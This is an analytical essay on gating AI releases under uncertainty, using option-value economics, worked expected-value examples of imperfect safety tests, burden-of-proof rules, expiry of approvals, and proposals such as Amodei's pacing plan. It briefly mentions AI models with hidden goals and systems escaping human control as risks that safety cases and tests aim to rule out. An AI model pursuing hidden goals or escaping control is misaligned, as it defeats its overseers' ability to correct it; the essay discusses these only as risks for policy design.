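The theory comes from Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and from Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would permanently destroy public forests. Planners who waited could still build it later. Henry proved that planners who replace each uncertain outcome with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

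Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the value of keeping the choice open as

option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]),

where D and P are the future benefits of developing the land and of preserving it. The first term is the average result for someone who finds out D and P before choosing. The second is the result for someone who has to choose now, using averages. The difference is never negative, because a person who learns something can always ignore it.

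Keeping a choice open has no value, though, if nothing the planners might find out would change their decision. OECD's *Quasi-option value* draws the same conclusion about ignorance that further information cannot resolve. Irreversibility also doesn't make an action wrong. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher treated it as lowering the benefits of acting, which a planner then weighs against the costs as usual.

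How the information arrives also matters. In the forest example, biologists can study the plants while the forest stands. But an oil company may find out whether there is oil off the California coast only by drilling. Fisher and Hanemann accept that the case for some development is stronger if only development produces the information. They add that a few exploratory wells may be enough to provide it.

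Researchers can look for hidden goals in existing models, or improve their tests, without building anything more capable. They probably have to build a more capable model to learn how it behaves, but they don't have to release it widely.

In 1980, the philosopher of technology David Collingridge wrote that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. The "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a version of this *Collingridge dilemma*. Collingridge assumed that the knowledge would eventually come. If uncertainty about AI's dangers stays wide, people who wait could lose control over the technology without gaining the knowledge they were waiting for.

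### A gate with numbers

Suppose a developer has built a system with a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it gains 1 if it is safe and loses 20 if it is dangerous, while not releasing it is worth 0. Releasing it untested is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 on average, so the developer should not do that.

If the developer has a test that is right 80% of the time for both safe and dangerous systems, then out of 100 such systems, 72 would be safe and pass, and 2 would be dangerous and pass. If the developer releases only systems that pass, the gate is worth 0.72 × 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.32, compared with 0.9 for a perfect test.

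If the test is right only 60% of the time, 54 safe systems and 4 dangerous ones pass. Releasing them would be worth 0.54 − 0.8 = −0.26, so the developer should stop even after a pass. A pass lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 7%, but releasing the system makes sense only if that chance is below 1 in 21, or 4.8%. The test result therefore doesn't change the decision, and the gate is worth 0. With these stakes, a test has to be right at least 69% of the time to be worth anything.

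The starting estimate matters as much as the test. The table shows how much a test adds to the best choice without one.

| Starting chance of danger | Best choice without a test | 60% test adds | 80% test adds | 95% test adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Release (0.98) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | Release (0.58) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| 10% | Stop (0) | 0 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| 20% | Stop (0) | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |

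The 80% test would not change the decision of someone who starts at 0.1% or someone who starts at 20%. The first would release the system even after a fail, and the second would stop even after a pass, so they could agree on what the test found and still want opposite decisions. The sceptics and the worried researchers in the 2023 study of AI disagreement were roughly this far apart, although their estimates were about AI as a whole.

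If waiting for the test lowers the payoff by 0.1, the gate in the main example is worth 0.22. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule that an investor should commit only when the cost of deferring a project exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. For a system with a 2% chance of danger, releasing it untested is better once the delay lowers the payoff by more than 0.12. For one with a 10% chance, a delay that lowers the payoff by more than 0.32 is a reason to abandon the system, because releasing it untested is still worth −1.1. A developer who wants to skip a slow test therefore has to show both that the delay would greatly lower the payoff and that the system is probably safe.

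All of this depends on the figure of 20, which is a guess. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value mattered considerably less than more ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. Similarly, people who disagree about an AI gate may mostly disagree about how bad the worst outcome would be.

### Unclear evidence and the burden of proof

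A gate's rules should state in advance what happens if the evidence is unclear. Suppose the 80% test gives a clear answer only half the time, and safe and dangerous systems are equally likely to get an unclear one. If the developer stops whenever the result is unclear, the gate is worth half as much as before, or 0.16. If the developer goes ahead instead, the gate is worth 0.16 − 0.55 = −0.39, which is worse than never releasing any such system. The rule for unclear results therefore matters more than most improvements to the test. If nobody sets it beforehand, the people who want to go ahead will argue about it when they have the most to lose from stopping.

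Whether a system is approved by default depends on who has the burden of proof and how heavy it is. Suppose a regulator can stop a system only by showing that it is more likely than not to be dangerous. Even a system that fails the 80% test has only a 31% chance of being dangerous, so the regulator could never stop anything and the gate would be worth −1.1. If the developer has to show that the chance of danger is below 4.8%, a system that passes the test meets the standard, because passing lowers the chance to 2.7%, while a system that fails does not. "More likely than not" is the right standard only when the possible loss is no bigger than the possible gain.

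A regulator who is unsure how likely danger is shouldn't default to the lowest estimate. If a 0% and a 20% chance seem equally plausible, the regulator should act as if the chance were 10%. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for arguing that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical new technology and that we should therefore "take the plunge". The post objects that if we had no idea what would happen, we would have no grounds for assuming it will be fine.

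Staged approval can also require proof that nobody can provide. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* against making approval depend on a *safety case*, a developer's argument that its system won't cause harm or escape human control. Westover thinks nobody currently knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgments with no principled basis while under great pressure to approve, so they would probably let dangerous models through.

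This is a good argument against expecting much from safety cases today, but a weaker one against putting the burden of proof on developers. If nobody can make a convincing case, approvers who apply the standard honestly will reject every such system, and Westover would like development to slow down anyway. The main concern is that approvers will knowingly accept unconvincing cases.

### Triggers, tests and expiry dates

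Safeguards take time to build, so a gate has to come well before the danger. On METR's newest tasks, AI's time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Suppose a safeguard takes a year to build, and a system will need it once its time horizon reaches a certain length. At that rate, a year is about 3.3 doublings, or a tenfold increase, so work has to begin when the horizon is a tenth of that length. If progress is twice as fast, work has to begin at a hundredth.

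Measurement error reduces this margin. The upper limit of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times its estimate. If the upper limit had been the true value, about nine of the twelve months would already have passed when the trigger was reached. Westover compares stopping at the last moment to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than the driver thinks.

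The trigger should be an observed result, because forecast dates move too much. A government that tied a rule to AI 2027's forecast dates would have had to rewrite it several times within a year. But companies can influence what anyone observes. Westover warns that blocking dangerous releases gives companies a reason not to release models or run them on tasks where they might misbehave. A trigger therefore needs to cover models that a company uses only internally, and someone outside the company has to be able to check the result.

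It usually makes sense to invest in better tests before reaching the gate. In the main example, raising the test's accuracy from 60% to 80% adds 0.32, and going from 80% to 90% adds another 0.29. Reducing the share of dangerous systems that pass helps more than reducing the share of safe systems that fail. Halving the first, from 20% to 10%, adds 0.2, while halving the second adds 0.09.

More tests of the same quality help only if their errors are independent. Requiring a system to pass three independent 60% tests would make the gate worth about 0.07. If all three tests share the same flaw, so that a system passes all of them or none, the gate is still worth nothing.

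Approvals should also expire. A system that passes the 80% test has a 2.7% chance of being dangerous. Suppose that each month there is a 0.5% chance that somebody finds a way to make it dangerous, perhaps by connecting it to new tools. After a little more than four months, the chance of danger is above 4.8%, and the test result no longer justifies keeping the system in use. The exact number of months means little, but it is close to the three to six months between Anthropic's risk reports. Experience in other fields also suggests that surprises continue after approval. American weapons programmes ended up costing an average of 16% more than was estimated when they were approved for production.

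### Steps that people can reverse

Collingridge answered his own dilemma by preferring technologies and decisions that people can easily correct if they turn out badly. This makes gates much less dependent on good tests. Suppose the developer in the example can start with a limited release to a few monitored customers. The developer gains 0.3 if the system is safe and loses only 2 if it is dangerous, because it can withdraw the system quickly. Even without a test, the limited release has an expected value of 0.27 − 0.2 = 0.07.

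The limited release also produces information, like an exploratory well. If it reveals with 90% accuracy whether the system is dangerous, the developer can use that result to decide on a full release, which would gain the other 0.7 if the system is safe or lose 20 if it is dangerous. That option adds 0.37 in expected value, for a total of 0.44, more than the 80% test achieved alone. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some standard conclusions about option value change when planners can choose between many levels of development, and a limited release illustrates why.

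This works only if the developer can withdraw the system. If a limited release of a dangerous system loses the full 20, the first step is worth −1.73. A company can stop serving a model, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded or that a foreign government has stolen. Using a model in AI research is also hard to reverse, because the discoveries remain after the company switches the model off. A regulator with few resources should therefore focus mainly on whether developers publish their models, how well they protect them from theft, and whether they use them to build successors.

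Delay can also be useful when nobody learns anything, because developers can use the time to make the system safer. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, separates the abilities to develop AI safely, to evaluate risk and to hold back development when necessary. A gate with a poor test doesn't evaluate risk well, but the delay can still give safety researchers time. In the example, they would have to cut the chance of danger from 10% to below 4.8% before the developer could release the system without a useful test. It is hard to say whether they could do that in a few months.

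### If-then commitments

Anthropic's original policy consisted of if-then commitments, a general approach that Holden Karnofsky described in the 2024 paper *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that ordinary users can't easily get that help from it.

Such commitments fit well with the rule about observable triggers. They also have a political advantage when uncertainty is wide, because people who expect the ability next year and people who doubt it will ever arrive can agree on what to do if it does. Sceptics should see little downside to the commitment.

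An if-then commitment doesn't by itself settle what happens when nobody can tell whether the condition has been met, as with Anthropic's biology threshold in May 2025. It also doesn't stop a company from rewriting a voluntary commitment as its models approach the threshold.

### RAND's triggers for reassessment

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by RAND, recommends looser triggers, based on results rather than dates. Planners should revise any assumption that AGI is far away if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research. The first trigger may be close, since METR put GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week. The second would be difficult to check, judging by METR's difficulty measuring AI's contribution at a single company.

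Staged approval also matches different policies to different evidence. Safety and security rules should respond to an AI system's capabilities before its release, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Policies on jobs can respond to observed changes in the labour market, but governments have to build the programmes they need years earlier. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts. This resembles Ord's advice to prepare for advanced AI arriving early while starting projects that take a long time.

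RAND warns against treating the triggers as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. RAND takes this as a sign that thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that people will dispute their significance when AI reaches them.

The same history supports the opposite conclusion at least as well. Policy may have stayed the same partly because nobody had committed to changing it. A trigger that leads only to a reassessment doesn't settle what happens by default, and the arithmetic above suggests that the default matters most. A reasonable compromise would be an automatic but temporary response, such as a fixed wait, during which people decide whether the milestone matters.

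### Amodei's plan

Anthropic's chief executive proposed something like this in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block releases, and even internal training, that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future models. A qualified agency could make that wait much longer.

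The wait is the most interesting part for anyone who expects uncertainty to stay wide. No one has to show that a model is dangerous for it to begin, so unclear evidence can't prevent it. The wait also comes before a step that is hard to reverse.

A delay is useful only if people use the time to learn or to improve safety. Sixty to 90 days is about long enough for one investigation like METR's assessment of Anthropic, which took 11 weeks and ended without a firm answer. It is too short for a study like the biology trial with 153 novices, which needed eight weeks for laboratory work alone and was published about half a year later.

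The power to block models is weaker by the standards above. If the government has to find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, it seems to carry the burden of proof. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed the reverse on the day Amodei's essay appeared, with companies having to prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold.

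Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports most of the plan but calculates that it would cause little delay. The table gives median delays from the AI Futures Project's model, which assumes that each wait applies to every improvement in an AI model.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
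|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei called that delay "very substantial" in such a close race. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The model had recently mispredicted the pace of progress, and Lifland stresses that the ranges around all its figures are wide.

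Others at the AI Futures Project prefer stronger measures that also need no safety test. Westover suggests barring AI models made in the last six months from AI research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. It estimates that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by about a year.

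Fixed limits avoid arguments about whether a particular model is dangerous, but they delay harmless models as much as harmful ones. They make the most sense while tests are poor, and a government could relax them as tests improve.

### Would a temporary stop become permanent?

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a pseudonymous forum post, argues that AI progress depends on a rush of investment that would be difficult to restart. A pause would therefore probably lead to an "AI winter", a long period with little funding. The post considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, is also against halting AI and resuming later in a worse position, but is more open to controlling its speed.

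Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts surveys, finds the fear of a permanent stop to AI development hard to understand. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Grace argues that people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable, and that people who fear a permanent stop are assuming today's society is much more capable of acting than its successors will be. This argument is convincing about a permanent stop, but less so about one that lasts ten years because investors have lost their money.

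Gates can reduce that risk if both approvals and refusals expire. A developer whose system fails should know what evidence would change the decision and when it can reapply. Investors can plan for a delay of known length much more easily than for an open-ended one.

### Safe systems that fail the test

In the worked example, 26 of every 100 systems fail, and 18 of those are safe, so most refusals are mistakes. The people harmed include those who would have benefited from a medicine or a cheaper service. RAND notes that such losses are easy to underestimate because nobody can count the innovations that never happened.

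False stops are nine times as common here as dangerous systems that pass, but their total expected loss is still smaller, at 0.18 compared with 0.4. Grace calls the stakes of regulating too much minuscule compared with those of regulating too little. That overstates the difference in this case, but it would be right if the worst outcome were hundreds of times as bad as the gain is good.

A failed system can be tested again, but a single pass should not be enough to approve it. With an 80% test, one fail and one pass cancel out, leaving the chance of danger at the original 10%, even if the two tests are independent. A second pass would lower it to 2.7%. A rule that let developers retest until they got one pass would soon approve nearly every system.

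### Competitors who do not wait

If one developer stops, a competitor may release a similar system anyway. Suppose there is a 50% chance of this, the competitor's system has the same 10% chance of being dangerous, and the competitor holds back if the first developer goes ahead. The expected value to society is then −0.55 if the first developer stops (half of −1.1) and −1.1 if it releases. The competitor reduces the benefit of stopping, but stopping is still better than releasing.

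That changes if the competitor is more careless. If its system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, releasing it is worth −3.2, so stopping is worth −1.6 and going ahead is better. The argument about competitors therefore holds only if the competitor's system would be much more dangerous and going first would keep it off the market. The second condition is often doubtful, because competitors usually respond to a release by hurrying.

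A law that covers all American developers removes part of the problem, but it doesn't cover Chinese developers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions and that it has other ways to restrain China.

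These replies work for delays of a few months. Westover estimates the American lead at several months. But Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei still wants coordination with China, but rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. If Lifland is right about the time needed, domestic gates alone can't delay development for long enough.

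### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, while the many small businesses that adapt models for their own use cannot. They also give safety advocates' usual reply, that small models carry risks too, especially if anyone can download and change them.

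A better reply is that the rules don't have to cover most small models. Amodei's proposals concern frontier companies, and a law could exempt any developer that spends less than a certain amount on training. Such a law would not cover dangerous small models from exempt developers, but it would answer most of Sacks's objection about cost.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raises a different worry in response to Amodei's first essay on the subject, published in September. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Westover has a similar concern about safety cases, which is that friendly auditors could approve dangerous companies.

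Amodei's November plan partly addresses Karpf's objection, because it would give the final decision to the government. According to Mowshowitz, it would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that followed the rules could still be liable for negligence. Approval would therefore not protect a company that knew its test results were misleading. Fixed waits and spending caps are less open to regulatory capture than safety cases, because they give officials less room to do favours.

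The industry is still regulating itself. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September, but eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.
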